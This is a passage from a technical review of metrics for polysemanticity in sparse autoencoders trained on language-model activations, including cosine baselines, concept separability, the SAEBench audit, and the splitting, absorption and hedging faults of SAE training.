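where the gamma function $\Gamma$ extends factorials to fractions. With 12 dimensions this comes to 0.235. With 768, the layer width of the language model GPT-2 Small, it comes to 0.029. A mean absolute cosine of 0.10 is therefore less than half the chance level in the small layer and more than three times the chance level in the large one. Without the width of the layer, the number means very little.

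Mean absolute cosine also varies from one random dictionary to another. For 16 random directions in 12 dimensions (120 pairs), its standard deviation is about 0.015, so most such dictionaries score between 0.20 and 0.27. If a trained SAE of this size scores 0.24, its directions are no better separated than random ones.

Even 0.235 can be the wrong baseline for a layer of 12 neurons. If the activations vary in only six of the 12 dimensions, the SAE's directions will mostly lie in those six, and the chance score rises to 0.34. If the directions have no negative entries, the chance score is 0.66. Host regularisation could plausibly change either property, so two hosts of the same width may need different baselines. Shuffling each direction's entries among the neurons and recomputing the score gives a baseline that preserves the signs and sizes of the entries. When the activations vary in fewer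 dimensions than there are neurons, a better baseline uses random directions drawn from within those dimensions.

SAE feature directions overlap more than random directions would. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) computed the cosines between SAE directions in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. In one layer of Pythia-70M, which is 512 dimensions wide, 85.5% of the values were below 0.1, whereas 98 or 99% would be for random pairs. When they grouped features whose cosines exceeded 0.4, the vast majority of groups contained a single feature, so strong overlap was limited to a small number of features.

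Averaging over all pairs of directions hides overlap that is concentrated in a few pairs, and can even give it a better score. For example, a dictionary of three directions in a plane, two of them identical and the third at right angles, has a mean absolute cosine of 0.33. This is better than the 0.5 for three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart, although the dictionary contains only two different directions. Squaring the cosines before averaging reverses the ranking, with 0.33 for the dictionary with duplicates and 0.25 for the three arrows.

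Taking the absolute value also gives an antipodal pair the same score as a pair of duplicates, even though a ReLU can separate antipodal features whenever only one of them is active. Latents that never fire also distort the mean. They tend to stay near their random starting directions, so a large number of them pulls the mean towards the chance level, whatever the other latents have learned.

### Weighting overlap by importance

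Overlap between two features that the network relies on presumably does more harm than overlap between two that it hardly uses. Weighted interference takes this into account by giving each feature an importance $I_i$:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} I_i\, I_j \cos^2(d_i, d_j)$$

Suppose three features have importances of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and only one pair overlaps, at 60 degrees. If the two most important features overlap, the interference is $2 \times 1 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.25$. If the two least important overlap, the interference is 0.025. The mean absolute cosine is 0.17 in both cases.

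This measure needs a baseline too. For random directions, its expected value is the sum of all the products $I_i I_j$ divided by $N$. With 16 directions in 12 dimensions and every importance set to 1, that is 240/12, or 20. The lowest possible value is 5.3, and 16 identical directions would give 240. Because the measure is a sum, it grows with the number of latents. Doubling every importance also quadruples it, so two interference values are comparable only if the dictionaries have the same size and importances.

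The weights are the weakest part. In a toy model the experimenter sets the importance of each feature, but the formula needs the importance of each latent, so the experimenter must first match latents to features. Weighting latents by their position in the dictionary doesn't work, because the order is arbitrary and changing it would change the result. In a real network, a reasonable substitute is the rise in the host model's loss when a latent is removed. But a regulariser can then lower the measured interference by changing the importances without changing any of the angles.

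### Distance from known concepts

Two directions can be at right angles while both are mixtures, like the axes of the two neurons in the 45-degree drawing. To detect this kind of mixing, a researcher has to know the true directions, which means constructing the data. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, define a score for this situation, as part of a theory of what an SAE gives up in sparsity or accuracy to keep its latents pure. Let $s_i$ be the largest squared cosine that latent $i$ has with any true concept. For $m$ latents, the score is

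$$P(C) = \frac{(1 - s_1) + (1 - s_2) + \dots + (1 - s_m)}{m}$$

Each latent contributes 1 minus its squared cosine with the nearest concept. Suppose there are two concepts at right angles and two latents. One latent points along a concept and contributes 0. The other is an equal mixture of the two concepts, at 45 degrees to both, so its squared cosine with each is 0.5 and it contributes 0.5. The average is 0.25.

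A latent that mixes $n$ perpendicular concepts equally contributes $1 - 1/n$, which is 0.75 for four concepts. Only a latent at right angles to every concept contributes 1, the worst possible score, even though it mixes none of them and is probably noise.

When the concepts are in superposition, $P(C)$ can instead count a mixed latent as pure. If three concepts lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, an equal mixture of two of them points exactly opposite the third. Squaring removes the sign, so a latent with this direction contributes 0, as a perfectly pure latent would.

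Crowding concepts into fewer dimensions also lowers the chance level. Mencattini and colleagues place 20 concepts in six dimensions in one experiment. If the concepts are scattered at random, a latent pointing in a random direction typically contributes about 0.37, because some concept is always fairly near. With 20 perpendicular concepts in 20 dimensions, it would contribute nearly 0.8.

$P(C)$ also doesn't measure how many concepts a dictionary covers, so a dictionary in which every latent copies the same concept scores a perfect 0. A latent's encoder direction can be mixed while its decoder direction is pure, so Mencattini and colleagues also use a joint version that adds the encoder and decoder scores. They acknowledge the more basic limitation that nobody can compute $P(C)$ for a language model, because the model's true concept directions are unknown.

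### Features per neuron

The measures so far don't take the host's neurons into account, so they, like capacity, can't show whether a neuron is polysemantic. One way to measure this is to count how many of the SAE's features involve each neuron, as Gong and colleagues did.

Their SAEs had 32,768 latents per layer, many with nearly the same meaning. A neuron that connects to ten latents for ten dog breeds is not polysemantic in any interesting sense, so they merged similar latents before counting. A language model wrote a short description of each latent, a second model turned the descriptions into vectors, and a clustering algorithm grouped latents whose descriptions had a similarity of at least 0.4. For each cluster, they kept the three neurons with the strongest connections and discarded any connection of 0.2 or less. A neuron's degree of polysemanticity is the number of clusters still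 connected to it.

The features were spread very unevenly. Among the neurons with at least one strong connection, more than a third were connected to only one or two clusters, while a few "super-neurons" were connected to more than 500. Strongly connected polysemantic neurons made up less than 5% of each layer.

The other 95% are not necessarily monosemantic, because the count may leave out the features that the host spreads most widely. A direction of length 1 has one entry per neuron, and the squares of the entries add up to 1. If the connection strength is the size of that entry, a feature with the direction (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) connects to three neurons, but a feature spread evenly over 100 neurons has entries of 0.1 and connects to none. A neuron could therefore take part in thousands of widely spread features and still count as unconnected.

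The counts also depend on the similarity cutoff for treating two descriptions as related. In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 10% of pairs of descriptions had a similarity of at least 0.4, and about 33% reached at least 0.3. A cutoff of 0.3 instead of 0.4 would therefore treat about three times as many pairs as related and give fewer, broader clusters, which would lower the counts.

Some neurons in language models take large values on almost every input, and many of an SAE's latents may include such a neuron simply because they have to reconstruct it. This may explain the super-neurons without assuming they have 500 separate meanings.

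### Telling concepts apart by activation

All of these methods use directions. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses activations instead, so the same test applies to neurons and latents. It takes labelled texts from five datasets. One labels words as nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs, another labels names by type, and the other three sort texts by news topic, by emotion and by subject category.

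They first measured overlap by listing the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept, then dividing the number of units on every list by the number on at least one list. For the four word classes, the overlap was about 38% for the neurons of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and about 18% for the units of an SAE with 16,000 latents. But this measure counts a unit that is highly active on every input as overlap, whether or not it has any particular meaning, and it misses a unit that mixes only two of the 14 subject categories.

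Their main measure, the concept separability score, uses the whole range of a unit's values. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of the unit's activation on inputs with concept $i$, let $M$ be the average of these $k$ distributions, and let $H$ be the entropy in bits. The score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

A unit's score is 0 if its activation has the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions never overlap. A layer's score is the average over its units.

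For example, suppose a unit is always either high or low, and the concepts are nouns and verbs. If the unit is high on 90% of nouns and 10% of verbs, $M$ is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit, and each concept's own distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference is 0.53, and the score is its square root, 0.73. If the unit is high on 60% of nouns and 40% of verbs, the difference is only 0.03, but the score is still 0.17.

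The square root makes weak separation look stronger than it is. When the concepts are equally common, the unit's activation supplies a fraction of the information needed to identify the concept, and that fraction equals the squared score. A unit that scores 0.34 supplies about 12% of the information, and one that scores 0.60 supplies 36%.

Fereidouni and colleagues computed the score using four SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and one SAE for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. L0 is the number of active latents per input.

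| Units measured | Word classes | News topics | Emotions | Subject categories | Types of name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16k latents, L0 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 16k latents, L0 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| SAE, 65k latents, L0 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| SAE, 65k latents, L0 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
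| DeepSeek neurons | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek SAE | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

The latents beat the neurons in every comparison, but some of the advantage comes from how the score works. Fereidouni and colleagues assign a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one concept, so a latent that fires only once in the dataset gets a perfect score. With four equally common concepts, a latent that fires on two inputs for reasons unrelated to the labels has a one in four chance of a perfect score. The host's neurons are active on every input, so they never benefit from this rule. Recomputing the scores with shuffled labels would show how much of the gap this effect explains.

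The same rule favours sparser SAEs, and the sparser SAE scores higher in all ten comparisons at equal width. This also weakens the claim that wider SAEs separate concepts better, because that claim rests on comparing a 16k-latent SAE with an L0 of 116 to a 65k-latent SAE with an L0 of 93, which is both wider and sparser. The 16k SAE scores higher than the 65k SAE with an L0 of 197 on three of the five datasets.

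A more fundamental problem is that the score measures how well a unit separates the labels the researcher chose, not whether the unit responds to one thing. A neuron with a value near 2 for verbs, 5 for nouns, 8 for adjectives and 11 for adverbs responds to all four, yet it scores 1. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this and suggest that such a neuron may still be considered monosemantic, which departs from the usual meaning of the word. Conversely, a latent that fires only on Korean text responds to one thing, but its score is close to 0 if the Korean texts are spread evenly over the news topics used as labels.

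Separability does have some practical value. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to erase one concept at a time by partially suppressing activations, and measured how much further accuracy fell on that concept than on the others. This gap had a correlation of 0.77 with separability, though much of the correlation may arise because latents tend to do better than neurons on both quantities. On the emotion data, the DeepSeek SAE has more than twice the separability of the neurons, but with the researchers' own erasure method its gap was slightly smaller (0.092, against 0.100 for the neurons).

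### Sorting the inputs that excite a neuron

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, looks for mixing without labels or an SAE. The method multiplies the vector that enters a neuron by the neuron's input weights, entry by entry, to get an embedding. Adding up the embedding's entries gives the neuron's input before any bias and the activation function, while keeping them separate preserves what the neuron was responding to. With weights (1, 1), the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give a sum of 2, but their embeddings are at right angles.

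For each neuron in GPT-2 Small, Foote collected up to 100 examples that produced at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation. He then clustered their embeddings, using a cosine distance of 0.5 as the threshold for merging. The median distance was 0.21 within clusters and 0.73 between them, compared with 0.31 and 0.63 when he left out the neuron's weights. The number of clusters is a rough measure of polysemanticity, but related behaviours can form separate clusters. For example, one neuron had six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events.

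Another neuron's main behaviour outnumbered its second by almost 50 to 1, so a reader who looked at a handful of top examples would have called the neuron monosemantic. Even a sample of 100 would miss a behaviour that rare about one time in seven. The 75% cutoff also excludes anything that activates the neuron only weakly.

### Which measure for which question

The angle measures and $P(C)$ describe the SAE's dictionary, and apply to the host only as far as the dictionary matches the host's features.

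| Measure | Question it answers | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute cosine | How much do directions overlap on average? | SAE |
| Weighted interference | Do the important directions overlap? | SAE |
| $P(C)$ | How far is each latent from a single known concept? | SAE, on constructed data |
| Features per neuron | How many groups of features load strongly on a neuron? | Host, as seen through the SAE |
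| Concept separability | How well does one unit's activation reveal a chosen label? | Host or SAE, depending on the units |
| Neuron embeddings | How many kinds of input strongly excite a unit? | Host, or SAE if applied to latents |

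## Do these scores track polysemanticity?

A language model's true concepts are unknown, so researchers who measure how much an SAE's latents mix concepts have to replace $P(C)$ with proxy scores. They might test whether a language model can describe what a latent responds to, or whether one latent is enough to identify French texts. Not knowing the true concepts also makes it hard to check that these scores track polysemanticity. Mencattini and colleagues propose working out how polysemanticity has to behave, then seeing which scores behave that way. Their theory explains well why SAEs mix concepts, but the check they derive from it does not work, and better evidence on whether the scores track polysemanticity comes from elsewhere.

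### Why a budget of active latents mixes concepts

The theory treats an SAE as a compression scheme. Its rate $R$ is the average number of active latents (L0), and its distortion $D$ is the mean squared reconstruction error. Adding polysemanticity $P$ gives the rate-distortion-polysemanticity function:

$$R^*(D_0, P_0) = \min \{\, R(\theta) : D(\theta) \le D_0,\; P(\theta) \le P_0 \,\}$$

This is the lowest rate at which any SAE $\theta$ can keep its error within $D_0$ and its polysemanticity within $P_0$. Lowering $P_0$ can only remove candidate SAEs, so the minimum rate either rises or stays the same. Purer latents may therefore require lower accuracy or more active latents, but the general result does not show how large this tradeoff is, or whether there is one at all.

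To calculate a size, Mencattini and colleagues assume for simplicity that each concept is either present or absent, the concept directions are at right angles, and the SAE has no biases. They also assume that each latent represents either one concept or a sum of several, with every weight equal to 1. A reconstruction is then a list of concepts, and its squared error is the number of concepts it omits plus the number it wrongly includes.

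Suppose the concepts are thunder, lightning and snow. Thunder occurs alone on 4% of inputs, lightning alone on 6%, both together on 20% and snow alone on 20%. The other half of the inputs contain none of them. An SAE has two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. If each latent represents a single concept, the best choice is lightning and snow. The SAE then misses thunder whenever it occurs, so the average error is 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24. If one latent instead represents thunder and lightning together and the other represents snow, the merged latent is wrong by one concept when thunder or lightning occurs alone, so the average error is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10.

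Call thunder $i$, lightning $j$ and snow $k$, and let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that $i$ and $j$ are present and $k$ is not. The merged SAE beats the pure one when

$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j$$

Here that is 0.20 > 0.06, and the difference of 0.14 is the error saved.

This SAE is limited both in how many latents it has and in how many can be active at once. To separate the two limits, suppose it has a third latent but still only one can be active at a time. With one pure latent per concept, it omits a concept whenever thunder and lightning coincide, and the error is 0.20. With latents for lightning, for thunder and lightning together, and for snow, the error is 0.04. The cap on active latents is therefore enough to make merging reduce the error, even when every concept could have its own latent. If two latents can be active, the three pure ones make no errors, but they use 0.70 active latents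 on average, while the merged set uses 0.50. In this model, if a pure SAE never reconstructs an absent concept, its average number of active latents plus its error equals the average number of concepts present, which is 0.70. It therefore needs at least 0.66 active latents on average to match the merged set's error of 0.04.

For the two-latent SAE with both latents allowed to be active, the condition becomes $p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$, which means that thunder has to be present on more than half of the inputs that contain lightning. Mencattini and colleagues emphasise that this depends on joint occurrence and not on correlation. This is strictly true, since two independent concepts that are each present on 60% of inputs meet the condition with a correlation of zero. But most features that people hope to find with SAEs are rare, and rare concepts can only meet the condition if they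 are strongly correlated. Two independent concepts that are each present on 1% of inputs occur together on only 0.01%, far below the required 0.5%.

Assuming that latents are all-or-nothing understates the pressure to mix concepts. Suppose thunder and lightning coincide on only 1% of inputs, while thunder alone stays at 4% and lightning alone at 6%. The inequality now fails, so the model predicts a pure lightning latent. But a real latent can point in any direction and take any positive value. If one such latent has to cover both concepts, the direction with the lowest squared error leans 22.5 degrees from lightning towards thunder. It lines up exactly with lightning only if the two never coincide. The pressure to mix also does not seem to depend on the concepts being at right angles. In their experiment with 20 concepts in six dimensions, Mencattini and colleagues again found that purer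 latents came with more error or more active latents.

### An audit of nine scores

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, and ran it on more than 200 SAEs, mostly trained on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Mencattini and colleagues used the published results for TopK and ReLU SAEs on Gemma to check whether nine of the scores behave as measures of polysemanticity should.

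They treat each score as an estimate $\hat{P}$ of polysemanticity and compute two numbers for it, $V$ and $\rho$. For $V$, they take every pair of SAEs in which one has no more active latents (rate) and no more error (distortion) than the other, and strictly less of at least one. They expect that SAE to be the more polysemantic of the two. $V$ is the fraction of pairs in which its $\hat{P}$ is lower than the other's, so a faithful score should have $V = 0$ and a random one about 1/2. For $\rho$, they rank all the SAEs by rate and by distortion, add the two ranks, compute the rank correlation of this sum with $\hat{P}$, and reverse its sign. A faithful score should have $\rho$ near +1.

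| Score | What it tests | TopK: $V$ | TopK: $\rho$ | ReLU: $V$ | ReLU: $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | Can a language model describe a latent well enough to predict where it fires? | 0.89 | −0.68 | 0.99 | −0.63 |
| Unlearning | Does suppressing latents remove knowledge of biology and spare other subjects? | 0.76 | −0.54 | 0.79 | −0.43 |
| Disentanglement | Can latents change a city's country but not its language? | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.86 | −0.49 |
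| Spurious correlation removal | Does removing a few latents rid a classifier of an unwanted cue? | 0.61 | −0.15 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Does removing one class's latents harm only that class's classifier? | 0.53 | +0.13 | 0.86 | −0.49 |
| Isolation | In the city test, do the other attributes stay the same? | 0.52 | +0.11 | 0.78 | −0.39 |
| Absorption | Does a general latent fail on cases that more specific latents take over? | 0.48 | +0.18 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
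| Splitting | Do several latents divide one concept between them? | 0.44 | +0.21 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Sparse probing | Can one or a few latents identify a labelled concept? | 0.35 | +0.19 | 0.71 | −0.30 |

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no widely used score clearly tracks polysemanticity. On the TopK SAEs, they report weak agreement only for splitting and sparse probing, although absorption also narrowly passes both thresholds. On the ReLU SAEs, no score passes both. Automated interpretation, the most expensive score because it needs a language model as judge, does worst throughout.

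### What the audit compares

The theory does not imply that a faithful score has a low $V$, so this result does not discredit the scores. The theorem concerns the lowest polysemanticity that any SAE could reach within a budget, whereas the audit compares SAEs that were trained for sparsity and reconstruction, not to minimise polysemanticity. The theorem is also too general to single out a faithful score, because it holds for any number assigned to each SAE, even its file size on disk. A looser budget admits more SAEs, so the lowest number available can only fall or stay the same.

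Even the true $P(C)$ can fail the pairwise test. In the earlier weather example with one active latent, the best SAE with two latents has an error of 0.10. One of its latents is an equal mixture of two concepts and the other is pure, so its $P(C)$ is 0.25. The best SAE with three latents has an error of 0.04 and a $P(C)$ of 0.17. Both have a rate of 0.50. The larger SAE has the lower error and is also purer, so $V$ counts the pair as a violation.

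This is probably what happened across much of the audit. Mencattini and colleagues do not state which dictionary sizes they included, but the suite that Karvonen and colleagues trained on Gemma has dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. At any one size, allowing more active latents normally lowers the error, so neither SAE in a pair has both fewer active latents and lower error, and $V$ has almost no pairs to compare. The two ranks also move in opposite directions, so their sum is nearly the same for every SAE and $\rho$ has little variation to correlate. Both $V$ and $\rho$ therefore depend mainly on whatever moves an SAE off the common trade-off curve, and the obvious candidate is a larger dictionary.

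Karvonen and colleagues found that automated interpretation improves with dictionary size for every type of SAE they trained, and often improves with fewer active latents. Those two trends alone would produce a $V$ close to 1. If the larger SAEs are purer, as in the weather example, a high $V$ even counts in favour of automated interpretation. The audit also doesn't explain how it turned scores that rise with quality into estimates that rise with polysemanticity. This matters because reversing a score's sign would change a $V$ of 0.89 to about 0.11.

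### Scores against known features

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, addresses the lack of ground truth by creating artificial activations from 16,384 known directions, some arranged in hierarchies and some much more frequent than others. He trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five architectures at seven levels of L0. All had 4,096 latents, so dictionary size could not confound the results. To measure each SAE's true quality, he paired its decoder directions one-to-one with the known directions and averaged the absolute cosines of the pairs.

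Sparse probing tracked true quality reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.70 when it used a single latent to detect one feature. But it saturated with 16 latents, when nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. At their usual settings, targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 and spurious correlation removal had one of 0.65. Spurious correlation removal usually removes ten latents, and its correlation fell to −0.64 when the test removed 500. Even at the usual setting, it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the scores from both perturbation and removal got worse as the SAEs trained for longer when the tests removed 500 latents. Chanin recommends against using either of these two metrics.

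This is a much better test than the audit, but it pairs directions one-to-one, so it measures something slightly different from $P(C)$, namely how well an SAE recovers the whole set of features. Chanin also could not test automated interpretation, which needs real text, or the city test, which needs a real language model. There is still some reason to worry about automated interpretation, since Chanin cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on both automated interpretation and sparse probing.

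### Words with several senses

Polysemous words provide another kind of ground truth, because dictionaries list their senses. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) use 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in half of the pairs and different senses in the other half, such as "space" meaning outer space in one sentence and the gap between someone's teeth in the other. For each sentence, they find the SAE latent that responds most strongly to the word. The two sentences should share this latent if the word has the same sense in both, and have different ones otherwise.

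Most of their SAEs decompose the fourth layer of GPT-2 Small. TopK SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, which zero any activation below a threshold, were designed to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. On this test, ordinary ReLU SAEs had the highest F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. F1 combines precision (how often a shared latent means a shared sense) with recall (how often a shared sense produces a shared latent). The types of SAE that reconstruct better therefore did not separate senses better.

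F1 is an awkward way to show this. An SAE that always gave both sentences the same top latent would have a recall of 1, a precision of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67 without separating any senses. Minegishi and colleagues point out that an SAE with random activations does equally well on specificity, the share of different-sense pairs that get different latents. Plain accuracy is safer because both of these SAEs would score 50%. The TopK SAEs in the comparison were also hardly sparse, with between 96 and 384 active latents for a layer of 768 neurons.

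The test is also narrower than polysemanticity. A latent that fires on the word "space" in any sense fails, even though it responds to one recognisable thing, while a latent that fires on both outer space and Korean text passes, even though the two are unrelated. Minegishi and colleagues add that the most active latent may reflect something other than the word's meaning.

### The latents that do most of the work

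When these scores average over latents, they usually weight each latent equally. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that this hides mixing where it matters most. They start from the idea that an SAE's latents should form an atomic interpretable unit basis, meaning a set of units to which an explanation can assign credit directly, without breaking them down further. Ideally, latents and concepts correspond one to one. From this they derive five requirements: no two latents duplicate each other, the latents cover every concept, each latent represents only one concept, no latent is dead, and only a few are active on any input.

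To see which latents matter most, the researchers define a latent's dominance as its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. (The shares used to compute effective features, $F$, are similar, but they divide a latent's total activation over all inputs by the total for all latents.) They sort the latents of each SAE into four equal groups by dominance and test each group separately. A language model writes a description of a latent from examples that activate it. A judge then uses the description to rank three new examples by how strongly they activate the latent, where one activation is low, one medium and one high. Random guessing gets the exact order one time in six.

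Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge got the exact order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. It did worse on the dominant latents in 65.2% of the SAEs. The gap was largest, at 5.9 percentage points, for BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the TopK limit across a whole batch of inputs. The gap was slightly reversed, but not statistically significant, for JumpReLU SAEs and for Gated SAEs, which use a separate gate to decide which latents fire.

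The gap of 2.3 points is small, and dominant latents may be harder to describe in a sentence because they respond to broad patterns, not because they mix concepts. Zhang and Wang found that the gap remains when they compare latents that fire equally often. In 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data, where no language model is needed as a judge, dominant latents were also less likely to fire within a single known concept. The synthetic result is the stronger evidence that at least some of the gap comes from latents mixing concepts.

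They also found more duplication among dominant latents. They counted two latents as near-duplicates if their decoder directions had a cosine above 0.7. In the median SAE, a dominant latent had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. Some of these pairs have the same function in different contexts. In an SAE on Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The two latents fired 316 and 57 times in a sample but only seven times together, and their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74. Adding either direction to the host model's activations made the same next word more likely in most of the prompts tested. $F$ counts such a pair as two features, and the extra duplication is concentrated among the latents with the largest shares, which affect $F$ the most.

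### Comparing two hosts

All of these tests check whether a score can rank SAEs on the same host. Comparing a regularised host with an unregularised one is harder, because the score also depends on what the host has learned. Karvonen and colleagues saw this when they moved from Gemma-2-2B to Pythia-160M. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a small dictionary nested inside larger ones, had a clear advantage on spurious correlation removal in Gemma but not in Pythia. They attribute this to the smaller model representing professions, demographics and spelling less well. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, and a regulariser could have the same effect. If dropout makes a host worse at representing professions, its SAE will score worse at finding them, whether or not the remaining features are more entangled.

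A classifier trained on all the layer's neurons can help distinguish the two. If it also gets worse at recognising professions in the regularised host, the host has probably lost some of the information. If it does as well as before while single latents do worse, the host or the SAE has spread the concept over more latents, which could still be splitting rather than mixing.

Small differences in these scores may be noise. Chanin re-ran the tests on one unchanged Gemma SAE with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single runs must be before the difference is reliable. This threshold is 0.016 for automated interpretation and 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent. Using 113 datasets instead of five lowers the sparse probing threshold to 0.004, which makes that version the best choice among the existing scores. These thresholds cover only scoring noise. Comparing hosts adds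 variation from training each host and each SAE.

To test whether regularisation increases mixing, a researcher should also run the same regulariser on a small host with constructed features, where $P(C)$ is available. If a score and $P(C)$ move in opposite directions there, the score is a poor guide to what the regulariser does in a larger network.

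## How does the autoencoder's own training change the reading?

For the same host network, the measured feature count and the overlap between directions depend on how many latents the SAE has, how strongly its training penalises activity, how much data it is trained on and which random weights it starts from. If one of these factors differs between the SAEs trained on two hosts, or affects the two results differently, a researcher can mistake a difference between the SAEs for an effect of the hosts' regularisation.

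### Widening the dictionary

Bereska and colleagues tested how the feature count depends on dictionary size in a small network trained on sparse parity. Each input has 12 random bits in three groups of four, plus three entries that mark one group as active. The network has to output whether the active group contains an odd number of ones. A task this small needs a limited number of features, so a count that keeps growing with dictionary size must be wrong.

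The host had one layer of 64 neurons. The SAEs ranged from half the layer's width (32 latents) to 16 times its width (1,024 latents), with L1 coefficients between 0.01 and 10. At coefficients of 0.1 and above, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept rising across all the widths. At 10 the penalty was so strong that the features disappeared and the count collapsed.

They compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets finer, and conclude from the plateau that $F$ measures structure in the host. The plateau does show that spare latents need not inflate the count, but $F$ could still level off at the wrong value. They also use the plateau to justify calling a coefficient of 0.1 appropriate, so using it to validate the measure is somewhat circular.

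### Splitting, absorption and hedging

The growth at weak penalties comes from feature splitting, in which a larger SAE uses several latents for what a smaller one represented as one feature. If a latent with a share $p$ of the total activation splits into $n$ latents that fire on different inputs and divide its activation equally, $F$ grows by a factor of $n^p$. In a layer with ten equally active features, splitting one of them into ten latents raises $F$ from 10 to 12.6, and splitting all of them this way raises it to 100.

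Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, distinguish two other faults. One is absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some of the cases the general one should cover. In their example, a latent for US cities fails to fire on New York and Detroit, and latents for those cities fire instead.

The sparsity penalty can make an SAE merge features that the host model represents separately. Suppose the host represents "US city" and "Detroit" as perpendicular unit vectors, and both features have the value 1 whenever Detroit comes up. An SAE with one latent per feature then has two active latents, with a total activation of 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two vectors can reconstruct the same activation with a value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training leads to the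 merged latent even though separate latents would match the host.

Absorption distorts both kinds of reading. The two latents now have a cosine of 0.71, although the host's features do not overlap. If 40% of inputs mention a US city and 10% mention Detroit, $F$ also rises, from 1.65 to 1.87.

The other fault, hedging, occurs when the SAE has too few latents to give every feature its own. Chanin and colleagues demonstrate it with a single latent and two features at right angles. The first occurs on 25% of inputs, and the second on a fifth of those and nowhere else. The latent should represent only the first feature, but it learned a direction that also contains the second at about a quarter of the first's strength. Reconstruction error alone explains this, since the least-squares direction for these inputs contains the second feature at 0.24 times the strength of the first.

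A stronger L1 penalty did not keep the second feature out of the latent when that feature occurred only with the first, because mixing it in does not make the latent fire more often. When the second feature could also occur alone but was still more likely to occur with the first, the latent was mixed at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and pure at 0.1. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent picked up a negative amount of the second feature at any penalty.

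To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. They also continued training a copy without the extra latents. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should shift along those of the new latents as the new latents take over features that the old ones had mixed in. They subtracted the shift expected along random directions. The remaining shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it did not reach zero even at 65,536 latents.

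| Fault | What happens | When it gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Several latents divide one feature | Wider SAE, weak penalty |
| Absorption | A specific latent takes over cases from a general one | Wider SAE |
| Hedging | One latent mixes in features that have no latent of their own | Narrower SAE |

Every SAE width is subject to at least one of hedging, splitting and absorption, so using the same width for both hosts can bias the comparison. Suppose a regulariser reduces the number of features in a layer from 10,000 to 5,000. An SAE with 8,192 latents has too few for the host trained without the regulariser and more than enough for the host trained with it. Hedging will then distort the first reading, and splitting or absorption will distort the second.

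### Too few or too many active latents

The average number of latents active per input, called L0, also matters. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs, whose L0 can be set directly, on artificial activations built from known features at right angles to each other. In their smallest model, each of five features is active on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. When they started an SAE at the correct directions and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from those directions, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature.

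A larger model had 50 features, with 11 active on average. When the SAE was trained with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also learned mixed directions, but many latents were still correct. Training cannot remove the mixing when L0 is too low, because the wrong dictionary reconstructs better. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error.

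Starting training with L0 too high does less damage than starting with it too low. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong features at the end.

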